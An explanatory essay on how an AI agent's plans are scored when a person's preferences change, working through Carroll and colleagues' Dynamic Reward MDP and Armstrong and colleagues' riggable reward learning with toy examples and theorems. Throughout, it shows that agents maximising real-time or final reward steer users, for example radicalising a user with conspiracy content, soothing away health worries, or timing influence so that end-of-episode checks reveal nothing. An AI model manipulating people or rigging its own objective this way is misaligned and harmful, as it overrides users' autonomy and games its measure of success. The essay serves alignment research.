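# Scoring an AI agent's plans by a person's later or end-of-episode preferences

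## What it means to score a plan by later preferences

An AI agent that works for a person over many steps needs a way to score its possible plans, and the natural basis is the person's preferences. But those preferences change over weeks and months, and the agent may cause some of the change. So a designer has to decide whether to count the preferences the person has at the start, at each moment along the way, or at the end of the episode. Scoring by later preferences has considerable advantages, but it lets the agent raise its score by changing what the person prefers.

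Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, introduce the problem with Alice, a user who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and order fast food. It is already unclear whether the assistant should obey the earlier or the later Alice. Now suppose the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. It therefore ignores her first instruction, soothes her, and supports her in a routine of unhealthy eating. Alice ends up satisfied and endorses what the assistant did, although the Alice who gave the first instruction might well have found it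 horrifying.

By stipulation, Alice is sincerely content at the end, and nobody has misread her. An objector therefore can't blame the result on bad measurement and must explain why her final verdict shouldn't settle the matter.

### A model in which the person can change

Most work on planning agents starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of decisions in sequence. At each time step $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the world moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$. A reward function $R$ gives that step a number, which here stands for how the person would evaluate it. The agent's policy, $\pi$, is its rule for choosing an action in every situation (a plan is one course of action it could follow), and the horizon, $H$, is the number of steps over which the reward counts. The best policy has the highest expected total:

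$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

The same $R$ rates every step. That is harmless in a board game, where the rules for winning stay put. Alice's ratings don't stay put, so Carroll and colleagues extend the model to a Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP), which has five parts:

- $S$, the possible states of the world, such as what Alice has in her fridge.
- $\Theta$, the possible cognitive states of the person. A cognitive state $\theta$ covers everything in the person that affects their evaluations at a given time, including preferences, beliefs and mood.
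- $A$, the actions open to the agent.
- $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$, a transition rule. It gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state together, given the present ones and the action.
- $R_\theta$, a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state.

The transition rule creates a problem because it lets one message from the assistant change both what Alice has for dinner and the preferences she will use to rate it. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function, so the same dinner can get a low rating under one $\theta$ and a high rating under another. If a single policy were best according to every cognitive state the person could reach, it would be natural to call that policy the right one. Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous when no such policy exists.

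Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever a state-of-the-art technique for learning rewards would output if someone ran it on the person now. Such techniques pick up hunger, bias and mistaken beliefs along with anything deeper, so "cognitive state" is a better name for $\theta$ than "preferences". It is unclear from Alice's story whether the assistant changed what she values or only what she believes about the risks of fast food. If her contentment rests on a false belief about her health, one could propose scoring the plan by how she would rate it with correct beliefs. Carroll and colleagues agree that it would be better to model beliefs separately, but they doubt that anyone can fully disentangle them from preferences in practice, and even with a model that managed it, someone would have to decide which beliefs to use when scoring the plan.

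### Three objectives that differ in one subscript

Running a policy produces a trajectory, written $\xi$, which is the full record of world states, cognitive states and actions. An objective $U(\xi)$ turns that record into a score. To do so it must specify the judging preferences, meaning the preferences that rate each step. Let $e_t$ stand for what happens at step $t$, that is, the state of the world, the agent's action and the state that follows. Real-time reward rates each step by the cognitive state the person has at that step:

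$$U_{\text{real-time}}(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(e_t)$$

Final reward rates every step, including the earliest, by the cognitive state the person has when the episode ends:

$$U_{\text{final}}(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(e_t)$$

Initial reward rates every step by the cognitive state the person had at the start:

$$U_{\text{initial}}(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(e_t)$$

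A planner that uses one of these objectives scores a candidate plan as follows.

1. It starts from the present state of the world and of the person, runs the plan forward through the transition rule, and so predicts what will happen.
2. The same run gives a prediction of the person's cognitive state at each step, $\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots, \theta_H$.
3. It takes the cognitive state that the objective specifies, applies the matching reward function to each predicted event, and adds up the numbers.

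When a plan could lead to more than one trajectory, the planner averages the scores of those trajectories. It scores each plan this way and keeps the one with the highest score.

In an invented example of what goes wrong, the episode lasts three evenings. Under the soothing plan, the assistant orders fast food every evening and tells Alice not to worry. She starts out worried, but is reassured after the first evening and stays that way. She rates an evening like this at −5 when worried and at 10 when reassured.

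| Evening | Alice that evening | Real-time reward | Final reward | Initial reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worried | −5 | 10 | −5 |
| 2 | reassured | 10 | 10 | −5 |
| 3 | reassured | 10 | 10 | −5 |
| Total | | 15 | 30 | −15 |

Under the alternative plan, the assistant serves a healthy dinner each evening. Alice stays worried and rates each dinner at 3. Since her cognitive state never changes, this plan scores 9 on all three objectives. Initial reward therefore favours the healthy dinners, while real-time reward and final reward both favour soothing her. These last two objectives differ in how they score the first evening of the soothing plan. Real-time reward includes worried Alice's dislike of that evening, but final reward leaves it out and uses the rating that the reassured Alice of the third evening gives it. Carroll and colleagues therefore describe final reward as "carte blanche"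 for influence.

The real-time total also adds numbers from worried Alice to numbers from reassured Alice, as if both used the same scale. Final reward avoids this within a plan, but comparing plans still assumes a shared scale, since the 30 comes from reassured Alice and the 9 from worried Alice.

A deployed system doesn't have to go through these steps explicitly. A reinforcement learning agent finds, by trial and error, whatever behaviour brings in reward, and it can learn how people's preferences respond to its behaviour just as it learns other regularities in its environment. Carroll and colleagues make this point about recommender systems, which can learn to exploit changes in users' preferences without any component labelled "preferences".

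### Steering, and what it is relative to

To say that the assistant changed Alice, one has to say what she would have been like otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare every policy with an inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, under which the agent always takes a do-nothing action. The cognitive states that the person goes through under inaction form what they call the natural reward evolution. It is a probability distribution over sequences of cognitive states, $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$. A policy influences the person, or steers them, if it leads to a different distribution:

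$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

An objective creates a steering incentive if every policy that is best by that objective steers the person. If even one of the best policies leaves the person's development as it would have been otherwise, the objective creates no steering incentive in this sense.

To fit final reward, the definition needs to extend the sequence $\xi^\theta$ by one entry, to $\theta_H$. The sequence currently stops at $\theta_{H-1}$, but final reward uses $\theta_H$, so an agent could change the person with its last action and get the full benefit without counting as having steered them. With a one-step horizon, the current sequence contains only $\theta_0$, which no action can change.

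Steering in this sense can be good or bad. A tutor who gets a pupil interested in geometry steers the pupil. Preventing a change also counts as steering. If the worry from Alice's health scare would have faded within a month anyway, an assistant steers her by keeping her worried and eating vegetables, but not by letting the worry fade. An incentive to steer therefore doesn't prove harm, and Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the user may be the main reason to build educational assistants and therapy chatbots.

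This comparison requires a do-nothing action, which is often hard to define in practice. Silence is a reasonable candidate for an assistant that sends occasional messages, but a social media feed has to show something. Researchers who measure how far ranking algorithms amplify content have used a reverse-chronological feed, random recommendations, another recommender and no platform at all as baselines, and their conclusion about whether the algorithm changed anyone can depend on which they choose. Carroll and colleagues accept this but still think the comparison is useful for theory. They add that designers have more reason to be careful about influence when nobody can say what inaction would be.

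The word "incentive" can also mislead, because it suggests that the agent is trying to change the person, while the definition also covers side effects of optimisation. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an objective that rewards only random behaviour. The best policy is then to act at random, regardless of the person. If acting at random happens to shift the person's cognitive state away from its natural course, the objective still creates a steering incentive, because optimising it causes the shift. Earlier work by Tom Everitt and others used the word only for cases where control over the person's preferences is itself a means to a higher score. This narrower definition makes sense if side effects tend to be milder than changes the agent has a direct reason to bring about. Carroll and colleagues doubt that this can be relied on in realistic settings, so they prefer the broader definition.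 Soothing Alice would count under either definition.

### Why anyone would use later preferences

Initial reward also has a problem, because early wishes go out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) observes that a personalised assistant typically targets the user's current inferred preferences and so fails to allow for later changes in the user or in society. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly criticises systems that rely on static snapshots of people's preferences, and cites simulations in which a fixed model of those preferences led to misaligned behaviour after they changed.

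A person's early preferences can also be bad ones. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot trained on his initial preferences. If Charlie initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he was bound to question their value later. His initial preferences therefore limit how much the therapy can help him.

Maximising initial reward doesn't reliably keep an agent from steering a person either. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it unless his AI assistant motivates him. Once he lives as a poet, he is averse to it. An agent that maximises his initial reward will push him into poetry and keep him there, because it scores that life by his original preferences and ignores his later aversion.

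Later preferences look better by comparison. The case for real-time reward is that the person living through a moment seems entitled to judge it. When Alice eats dinner on Thursday evening, it isn't obvious why her preferences from last January should overrule her about whether she is enjoying it. The case for final reward is that people learn and generally refine their judgements over time. Someone looking back on a course of treatment or a year of piano lessons knows things about it that they couldn't have known at the start. People rely on the same intuitions when they defend an intervention by predicting that its target will be glad of it afterwards.

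Both arguments are reasonable when the person changes through experience and reflection, but they are much weaker when the agent being evaluated causes the change. The case for final reward in particular treats the distance between $\theta_0$ and $\theta_H$ as a measure of what the person has learned. If the agent chooses $\theta_H$ to raise its own score, that distance may no longer measure learning.

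### The warning and where it came from

Carroll and colleagues warn that AI systems that straightforwardly optimise for users' future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. They credit this warning to *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and to a 2022 paper by Carroll and others. According to one reader's discussion, *Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?*, Russell also asks whether it could ever make sense for someone who prefers A to B to choose to become a person who prefers B to A. The switch looks like a loss by that person's current preferences, which is some reason to be suspicious when a machine makes it for them. In a separate chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell argues that algorithms that select content to maximise clicks will learn to manipulate people into clicking more predictably. Being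 predictable is a little different from being easy to satisfy, but in both cases the score improves because the person has changed.

Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) raised the idea before the book did, warning that an agent could gain an incentive to modify humans so that they become easier to please. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) analyses a related case, in which agents can rewrite their own goals. It finds that "hedonistic" agents, which judge the future by the utility function they will have then, are encouraged to change that function. These agents change their own goals rather than a person's, but in both cases the agent can alter the standard used to evaluate its plans.

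How easy a preference is to satisfy can depend on the scale of its ratings. *Optimisation in Manipulating Humans*, an undated online essay, describes the general failure, in which an AI told to maximise whichever goal the human agrees to has an incentive to get the human to agree to the goal on which it can most easily reach a high value. The essay adds that rescaling the possible goals individually changes which one the AI has an incentive to promote. The invented numbers for Alice show the same effect. If we divide all of reassured Alice's ratings by five, she gives each evening of fast food a 2 instead of a 10, but she still likes and dislikes the same things in the same order. The soothing plan now scores 6 on final reward and −1 on real-time reward, against 9 for the healthy dinners, so it loses on both. Whether an AI scores higher by steering her, and in which direction, can therefore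 depend on how the ratings of one cognitive state compare in size with those of another, and it is far from clear that such comparisons mean anything.

### Why a bigger state does not settle it

The problem may seem to come from leaving Alice's cognitive state out of the state of the world, even though it affects the reward. If the state were instead $(s_t, \theta_t)$, a single reward function could depend on it, and the DR-MDP would become an ordinary, unambiguous MDP.

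Carroll and colleagues reply that adding the person's cognitive state to the model either chooses implicitly which cognitive state rates each step or leaves that choice open. The reward for one step in the augmented model has the form $R(s_t, \theta_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1})$, which includes the cognitive states before and after the action. The most straightforward reading uses $\theta_t$ to rate the step. But that is real-time reward, so the designer would adopt the objective that rewards soothing Alice without explicitly choosing it. On the other reading, the model doesn't specify which cognitive state should rate the step, and the designer still has to choose. The augmented model also makes it awkward to express how a person in one cognitive state would evaluate what happens to them in another. For example, someone who is not currently under anybody's influence may strongly object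 to a future in which they are happily manipulated, and that objection is part of what a designer needs to weigh.

More generally, Carroll and colleagues prove that for any objective $U(\xi)$ on a DR-MDP, there is an ordinary MDP with the same best policies. The construction puts the whole history into the state and gives zero reward at every step except the last, where the reward is $U(\xi)$. Because it works equally well for initial, real-time and final reward, it can't help anyone choose between them.

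Another option is to set aside the person's changing evaluations and use their "true" reward function, the one that properly balances the claims of their earlier and later selves. Carroll and colleagues doubt that such a function exists and argue that we couldn't find it even if it did. Inferring it from people's actual ratings would require an accurate model of how those ratings go wrong, and nobody has a scalable way to build one. Eliciting it directly would require the person to be fully informed and free of bias, which real people never are.

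A more modest option is to ask people how they want to be changed. The DR-MDP captures such wishes only indirectly, through how a person rates the agent's actions, and Carroll and colleagues list this among its limitations. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats these meta-preferences separately, as limits on what a policy may do, including how far it may shift a person's preferences or beliefs and whether it may shape what they come to care about. Alice's first instruction, to refuse her later requests, is already close to being a meta-preference. But she holds it at a particular time, like any other preference, and an assistant that can soothe away her worries about fast food can presumably remove this preference too.

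## A recommender that can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist

The example of Alice's three evenings compared only two plans. Carroll and colleagues give an example small enough that a reader can check every possible plan. At each step, a recommender system either shows Bob conspiracy content or does nothing. Only Bob's cognitive state can change, and it is either natural or influenced. He starts out natural. Whatever his current state, conspiracy content makes him influenced at the next step, and inaction makes him natural.

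| What the recommender does | Natural Bob's rating | Influenced Bob's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Shows conspiracy content | −100 | 100 |

Each Bob rates the recommender's actions the same way regardless of which Bob is watching. Natural Bob therefore objects to conspiracy content even in a future where he has become a conspiracy theorist and wants it. Influenced Bob wants the content to continue even if he stops believing in it. Natural Bob's ideal policy never shows the content and influenced Bob's always does, so the example is normatively ambiguous.

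Carroll and colleagues made up the numbers, but chose values Bob might plausibly give if asked, in each state, to put a value on each action. They think a man with a low opinion of conspiracy theorists could well object most strongly to what he would watch if he became one.

### Counting Bob's objection once or not at all

Suppose the recommender shows conspiracy content at every step. Under real-time reward, natural Bob rates the first step at −100. He is influenced from then on and rates each of the remaining $H-1$ steps at 100:

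$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100H - 200$$

Constant inaction keeps him natural and earns $10H$. Steering earns more once $90H > 200$, which means from $H = 3$.

Under final reward, Bob's preferences at the last step determine the rating of every step. If the recommender always steers him, he ends up influenced and gives 100 to every step, including the first, for a total of $100H$. If it always does nothing, he ends up natural and the total is $10H$, as before.

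| H | Inaction, either objective | Steering, real-time reward | Steering, final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 | 400 |
| 5 | 50 | 300 | 500 |

Plans that mix steering and inaction don't do better on either objective. Under real-time reward, each step of delay before steering earns 10 and gives up a later step worth 100. Pausing after steering is worse, because influenced Bob rates inaction at −100. He also becomes natural again, so the recommender has to influence him a second time. Under final reward, the last action determines which Bob rates the plan, and each Bob gives his highest total to a plan that repeats one action.

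The difference between the objectives is clearest in the one-step case. The recommender shows natural Bob a single conspiracy video, which he rates at −100. By the end of the step he is influenced and would rate the same video at 100. Real-time reward uses his original rating, so the recommender does better to leave him alone. Because final reward uses only his later rating, showing him the video scores 100 despite his original objection.

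Real-time reward does count the objection, but only once. It is natural to think that a stronger objection would protect Bob, so suppose natural Bob rates conspiracy content at $-c$ instead of −100. Steering then earns more than inaction when

$$H > \frac{100 + c}{90}$$

With $c = 1{,}000$, steering gives the higher total rating from the 13th step, and with $c = 10{,}000$, from the 113th. Any fixed objection only delays this point, because Bob objects for one step and approves for all the others. This assumes that it makes sense to add ratings from different times.

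To rule out steering at every horizon, natural Bob would have to object more strongly as the horizon grew. Carroll and colleagues treat this as strategic voting between Bob's two selves. Natural Bob would be setting his rating in response to influenced Bob's, so influenced Bob could fairly ask to do the same. Influenced Bob would then raise his own rating until steering scored higher again, natural Bob would respond, and the ratings would never settle.

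Initial reward protects Bob in this example only because he starts in his natural state. If he is already influenced when the developers learn his reward function, the best policy shows him conspiracy content forever. If chance then returns him to his natural state, the policy pushes him back, against his wishes at that point. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They add that relearning his preferences from time to time might not help, since influenced Bob may ask to stay as he is.

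### A theorem about long horizons

Bob's numbers make steering look very profitable, and one might suspect that they are doing all the work. But Carroll and colleagues prove that for real-time reward the result holds for a broad class of cases. Their theorem applies to a DR-MDP with finitely many states and actions that meets these conditions:

- The person has two possible cognitive states, the starting one, $\theta_0$, and a changed one, $\theta_\Delta$.
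- Transitions are deterministic, so each action has a single, certain result.
- The person reaches $\theta_\Delta$ only if the agent takes a particular influencing action in a particular state of the world, which the agent is able to reach.
- The change is irreversible.

Let $\bar r(\pi, s, \theta)$ be the average real-time reward per step that policy $\pi$ earns in the long run when it starts from world state $s$ and cognitive state $\theta$. Let $s'_\Delta$ be the state of the world just after the influencing action, and let $\Pi_0$ be the set of policies that never change the person. The theorem requires some policy $\pi$ and some positive number $\epsilon$ for which

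$$\bar r(\pi, s'_\Delta, \theta_\Delta) - \max_{\pi_0 \in \Pi_0} \bar r(\pi_0, s_0, \theta_0) > \epsilon$$

If the agent can get a higher long-run average reward from the changed person than it can ever get from the unchanged one, then for every sufficiently long horizon, every policy that maximizes real-time reward steers the person.

The proof constructs a steering plan and shows that it eventually overtakes all the others.

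1. The agent takes the shortest route to the state where it can change the person, changes them, and from then on follows $\pi$. Call the number of steps up to and including the change $k$.
2. Those $k$ steps may earn very low ratings, but their total is fixed. When we average it over $h$ steps and let $h$ grow, its contribution shrinks to zero. The long-run average of the whole plan therefore equals the average after the change.
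3. By assumption, this average is more than $\epsilon$ above that of any policy in $\Pi_0$. Over a long enough horizon $h$, the steering plan's total therefore exceeds the other policy's total by more than $\epsilon h$.
4. Each policy in $\Pi_0$ has its own horizon beyond which this holds. Carroll and colleagues take the largest of these horizons, and beyond it no policy that leaves the person unchanged can be best.

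The last step assumes that there are finitely many policies, which is false if a policy may also depend on how much time is left. The conclusion still holds. In a finite deterministic world, a long run without steering consists of repeated loops plus a leftover stretch of limited length, so its total exceeds $h$ times the best average in $\Pi_0$ by at most a fixed amount. The steering plan's advantage therefore grows without limit.

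The condition doesn't depend on how strongly the person initially objects. The strength of the objection affects how long the horizon has to be, which the theorem doesn't specify, but no finite objection can prevent the result.

Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover Bob, because his change is reversible. A single step of inaction returns him to his natural state, so the recommender has to keep showing him conspiracy content to keep him influenced. The direct calculation establishes the result in his case, but the reasoning about averages still explains it. Influenced Bob scores the content that keeps him influenced at 100 per step, while natural Bob scores inaction at only 10. Reversibility would matter more if keeping someone changed required actions that the changed person disliked.

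### What "cheap to satisfy" means

The theorem concerns real-time reward. The following derivation, which is not from Carroll and colleagues' paper, gives a matching result for final reward. Suppose that outcomes are certain and that the agent can choose the person's end state freely, meaning that it can combine any end state $\theta$ with any sequence of events it is able to bring about. For each $\theta$, let

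$$V(\theta) = \max_{e_0, \dots, e_{H-1}} \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_\theta(e_t)$$

This is the highest total that any attainable course of events can get from a person in state $\theta$, by that person's own ratings. A plan that ends with the person in $\theta$ can score at most $V(\theta)$, because final reward uses the ratings of $\theta$ for every step. The agent can also reach that maximum, by bringing about the events that $\theta$ rates highest and making sure that the person ends up in $\theta$. The best available score is therefore

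$$\max_{\pi} U_{\text{final}} = \max_{\theta} V(\theta)$$

The agent chooses a plan, and with it the preferences the person ends up with, so that the plan scores as high as possible by those preferences. If no plan that leaves the person with the preferences they would have had under inaction can reach that score, every optimal plan steers the person toward different preferences.

For an agent that maximises final reward, $\theta$ is easier to satisfy than $\theta'$ when $V(\theta) > V(\theta')$. For Bob, $V$ is $100H$ in the influenced state and $10H$ in the natural one. His recommender can't choose his end state separately from the events he rates, because its last action is one of those events and also causes his end state. This doesn't change the result, because the plan that Bob likes best in each state also leaves him in that state.

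Natural Bob is easy to please in the ordinary sense, since he gives a positive rating even to a recommender that does nothing. Influenced Bob rates the same inaction at −100. Final reward still favours influenced Bob, because it counts only the rating he gives when he gets what he wants, and the recommender can always supply that. The pressure isn't always towards low or lazy tastes. Suppose an assistant could leave someone with a love of daily walks, which they would rate at 5, or a love of playing the cello, which they would rate at 50. If it can provide either activity, an assistant maximising final reward will instil the love of the cello.

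The comparison also depends on where each scale has its zero. If we add 100 to both of natural Bob's ratings, he prefers inaction by as much as before. But he now rates it at 110, which makes him easier to satisfy than conspiracy-theorist Bob, so final reward no longer favours steering him.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies the same structure in agents that learn their reward function while already acting on it. Its running example is a child who will adopt whichever career goal a parent recommends. The goal of becoming a banker is easy to fulfil and yields a reward of 10, while the goal of becoming a doctor yields 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking them teaches the child nothing. The child chooses a goal by choosing whom to ask, and a child who maximises reward asks the mother.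 Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy affects which reward function the agent can expect to end up with.

They also show that ruling out rigging is not enough. In a second example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without changing the sides. Each reward function still comes up half the time, so the process isn't riggable. But the agent is now rewarded for losing, which is much easier to arrange than winning.

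The definition of steering has a gap because it depends only on how likely each sequence of cognitive states is. If users normally split evenly between two tastes, an agent could keep that split but give each taste to the users for whom it is easiest to satisfy, and still not count as having steered anyone. Armstrong and colleagues' stricter condition, uninfluenceability, requires the reward function to depend only on facts about the environment that the agent cannot control. Bob's end-of-episode preferences clearly fail this condition.

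An agent that can't choose end states freely can still gain by timing its influence. For Parfit's would-be poet, Carroll and colleagues calculate that the best policy by final reward keeps him living as a poet until the last step, then leaves him alone. His old ambition returns in time for the final rating, and he then approves of the whole period. A check on his end preferences alone would reveal nothing wrong, because they are the ones he would have had anyway, but the agent has kept him in a life he was averse to while he lived it.

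### What a shorter horizon changes

Under real-time reward, limiting the recommender's horizon to two steps seems a simple way to keep it from steering Bob, because steering is worthwhile only from the third step. This also works if the recommender runs indefinitely and makes a new plan at every step. It then never shows natural Bob conspiracy content when planning two steps ahead, but always does when planning three.

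Shorter horizons discourage influence for two reasons. An agent can't carry out a form of influence that takes more steps than its horizon, so it can't learn during training that such influence increases its reward. And when the influence does fit within the horizon, a shorter horizon leaves less time to make up for the reward the agent gave up to exert it.

But a short horizon can also hide the later harms of influence. Carroll and colleagues work through a case in which the person at first rates inaction at 1 and steering at −10. After two steps of steering, the person instead rates inaction at −10 and steering at $11 - t$ at step $t$, counting from zero. Their rating of steering therefore falls from 9 at step 2 to below zero from step 12 onward. The agent's first action commits it to steering for the whole episode or not at all. The totals under real-time reward are as follows.

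| H | Steering | Inaction | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | 1 | Inaction |
| 2 | −20 | 2 | Inaction |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | Inaction |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | Steering |
| 11 | 25 | 11 | Steering |
| 15 | 19 | 15 | Steering |
| 16 | 15 | 16 | Inaction |
| 20 | −11 | 20 | Inaction |

Steering is best only at horizons from $H = 6$ to $H = 15$. Cutting the horizon from 10 to 5 therefore removes the incentive to steer, but cutting it from 20 to 10 creates one. A designer can't tell which effect a given cut will have without knowing roughly where the thresholds lie.

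Final reward widens the range of horizons at which steering is better. With the same numbers, the changed person also rates the first two steps, at 11 and 10 instead of −10 each. Steering is then better at every horizon from 2 to 20, and the two plans tie at 21.

Carroll and colleagues also construct a deliberately artificial case in which steering is best at every odd horizon and inaction is best at every even one. One plan earns 1 at every step. The other earns slightly more than zero at first and then alternates between 2 and 0, so the plan with the higher total changes with each step. The theorem doesn't apply because both plans have a long-run average of 1.

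A short horizon also doesn't help Bob once he has been influenced. A recommender that looks only one step ahead compares his rating of 100 for more conspiracy content with his −100 for inaction, so it shows him more. A single step of inaction would return him to his natural state, but he currently rates that step as the worst option. Under final reward, shortening the horizon doesn't help even when he starts in his natural state, because steering him already scores highest at the shortest horizon, $H = 1$.

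### Harm and discovery

These results don't show that the highest-scoring plan does any harm. The words "conspiracy theorist" will make most readers feel that Bob's recommender wrongs him, but the same numbers also fit a personal trainer who nudges a tired client into exercising. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure of a case may not be enough to identify the right behaviour.

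The results also don't show that a trained system would find the steering plan. The calculations assume an agent that already knows Bob's ratings and how he changes, but a system that learns by trial and error has to come across the plan first. In Bob's game this is easy, since two conspiracy videos in a row are enough to reveal that a rating of −100 can turn into 100. If it instead took fifty in a row to convert him, and a single break undid all the progress, steering would still be the best plan under real-time reward for $H \geq 112$. But a learner that chose between its two actions at random would show fifty in a row only about once in $10^{15}$ attempts. It would also receive fifty ratings of −100 along the way, which would train it to avoid those videos.

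Real preferences probably shift gradually more often than all at once. If each small shift increases reward slightly, a learner can reach the whole plan through successive improvements, without having to find it by chance. How often this happens in practice depends on facts about people and training methods that the model assumes. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues still considered it an open empirical question whether deployed recommenders discover such harmful long-term strategies.

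## Steering that the person rejects both before and after

After the recommender turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, he wants the videos it shows him, so one could treat his case as a disagreement between his earlier and later selves about what is good for him. Carroll and colleagues also describe a case without this disagreement. The person would prefer to be left alone both before and after their preferences change, but an agent that maximises real-time reward steers them anyway.

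### A person who never wants it

As in Bob's case, steering puts the person in a changed state at the next step, and inaction returns them to their original state.

| What the agent does | Rating in the original state | Rating in the changed state |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 25 |
| Steers | 0 | 20 |

In both states the person rates inaction 5 points above steering; the changed person only rates everything 20 points higher. Never steering is therefore the best policy by either set of preferences, so the case isn't normatively ambiguous. Suppose an assistant can give its user a pep talk each morning that puts them in a mood to rate everything more generously until the next day. They would rather skip the talk whether or not they are in that mood.

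Carroll and colleagues show that the best policy under real-time reward is to steer at every step except the last. The totals below are not in their paper. With $H = 10$, the person rates the first pep talk at 0, because they are still in their original state. They rate the next eight at 20 each. At the tenth step the agent does nothing, which the changed person rates at 25:

$$0 + 8 \times 20 + 25 = 185$$

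Doing nothing for ten steps earns only $10 \times 5 = 50$. The agent stops at the last step because there are no later steps for which it needs a generous rater.

Final reward reverses the timing, because the last action determines who does the rating. The agent therefore does nothing for nine steps and gives a single pep talk at the tenth. The changed person then rates the whole episode:

$$9 \times 25 + 20 = 245$$

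Constant inaction again scores 50. The steering plan scores nearly five times as high, even though the person's life is the same as under inaction for nine steps and the agent then does one thing they dislike. Its score is higher because it is calculated from the person's later preferences, which give higher ratings than the original ones.

| Plan for ten steps | By the original preferences | By the changed preferences | Real-time reward | Final reward |
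|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never steer | 50 | 250 | 50 | 50 |
| Steer nine times, then stop | 5 | 205 | 185 | 5 |
| Do nothing nine times, then steer | 45 | 245 | 45 | 245 |

Anyone who scored the plans by one fixed set of preferences would choose never to steer, whichever set they used. Steering raises the agent's score only because the agent compares a total computed from one set with a total computed partly or wholly from another.

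A defender of real-time reward can reply that if the person enjoys life more in the changed state, the generous ratings of 20 points per step reflect a real benefit that outweighs the unwanted pep talk. Carroll and colleagues raise this possibility but favor the person's autonomy. The person rejects the pep talk under both sets of preferences, and they think any comparison between the two states should already be part of how the person rates the agent's actions. This argument is persuasive if the person knows what the pep talk will do to them, but less so if they rate only the ten minutes of talking and don't know that their mood for the rest of the day depends on it.

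Carroll and colleagues define a test that would rule out this kind of steering. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if it scores at least as high as constant inaction under every set of preferences the person could reach. Both steering plans fail under the preferences the person has before the steering and under those they have after it. But the test is very cautious. In Bob's case, inaction is the only policy that passes, and the same would be true for many useful services that some version of the user would object to.

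### Derek, who likes poetry only when he isn't writing it

The agent can also raise its score by changing, at the last step, the preferences of the would-be poet from the previous section, whom Carroll and colleagues call Derek. It stops steering him just in time for his old ambition to return, and he then approves of the whole period.

Derek rates each step of the poet's life at −10 while he lives it. Final reward excludes those ratings, but real-time reward counts them, so an agent that maximises real-time reward leaves Derek alone. That agent would still give the pep talks, so counting ratings as they occur protects people from a life they dislike only if they keep giving it low ratings.

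The last-step switch requires the agent to know when the episode ends. Carroll and colleagues also analyse the case with no fixed end, where the agent makes a new $H$-step plan at every step and carries out only its first action. For any $H$ above 1, an agent maximising final reward then influences Derek forever, because each plan ends with his release but the agent replaces the plan before reaching that step.

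The paper does not apply this reasoning to the pep talks, but doing so gives the opposite result. Under final reward, each plan starts with inaction and ends with a pep talk, so the agent keeps putting the pep talk off and never gives it. Under real-time reward, each plan of two or more steps starts with a pep talk, so the user gets one every morning. Knowing that an agent maximises final reward is therefore not enough to predict whether it will keep a person permanently in a state they dislike or leave them alone.

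### Giving up reward on every candidate

So far the agent has known the person's ratings in advance. An agent that has to learn them while acting can incur the same kind of loss, as Armstrong and colleagues prove in their work on the child who picks a career by choosing which parent to ask. They describe a learning process by the probability $P(R \mid h)$ that it assigns to each candidate reward function $R$ after a complete history $h$ of actions and observations. A policy is then worth

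$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h)\, R(h)$$

The reward function the agent has learned by the end scores the whole history, including everything that happened before the agent learned it. If the person's end state determines that function, this scoring method is final reward.

To define the previous section's riggable process exactly, let $e(h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h)\,R$ be the average of the candidate reward functions after history $h$, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if, from any point in the interaction, the expected value of $e(h)$ is the same for every policy, and riggable otherwise.

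Every uninfluenceable process, meaning one whose reward function depends only on facts beyond the agent's control, is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, they can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history, and therefore the same best policies. The construction may require a larger set of possible environments and new reward functions. For example, if each parent is independently and equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", the construction assigns the world in which both say "banker" a reward function equal to one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function. The agent behaves as if it were learning facts about the world, but nobody proposed the reward functions involved. This is how an unriggable agent can still reverse its goals, as in the chess example.

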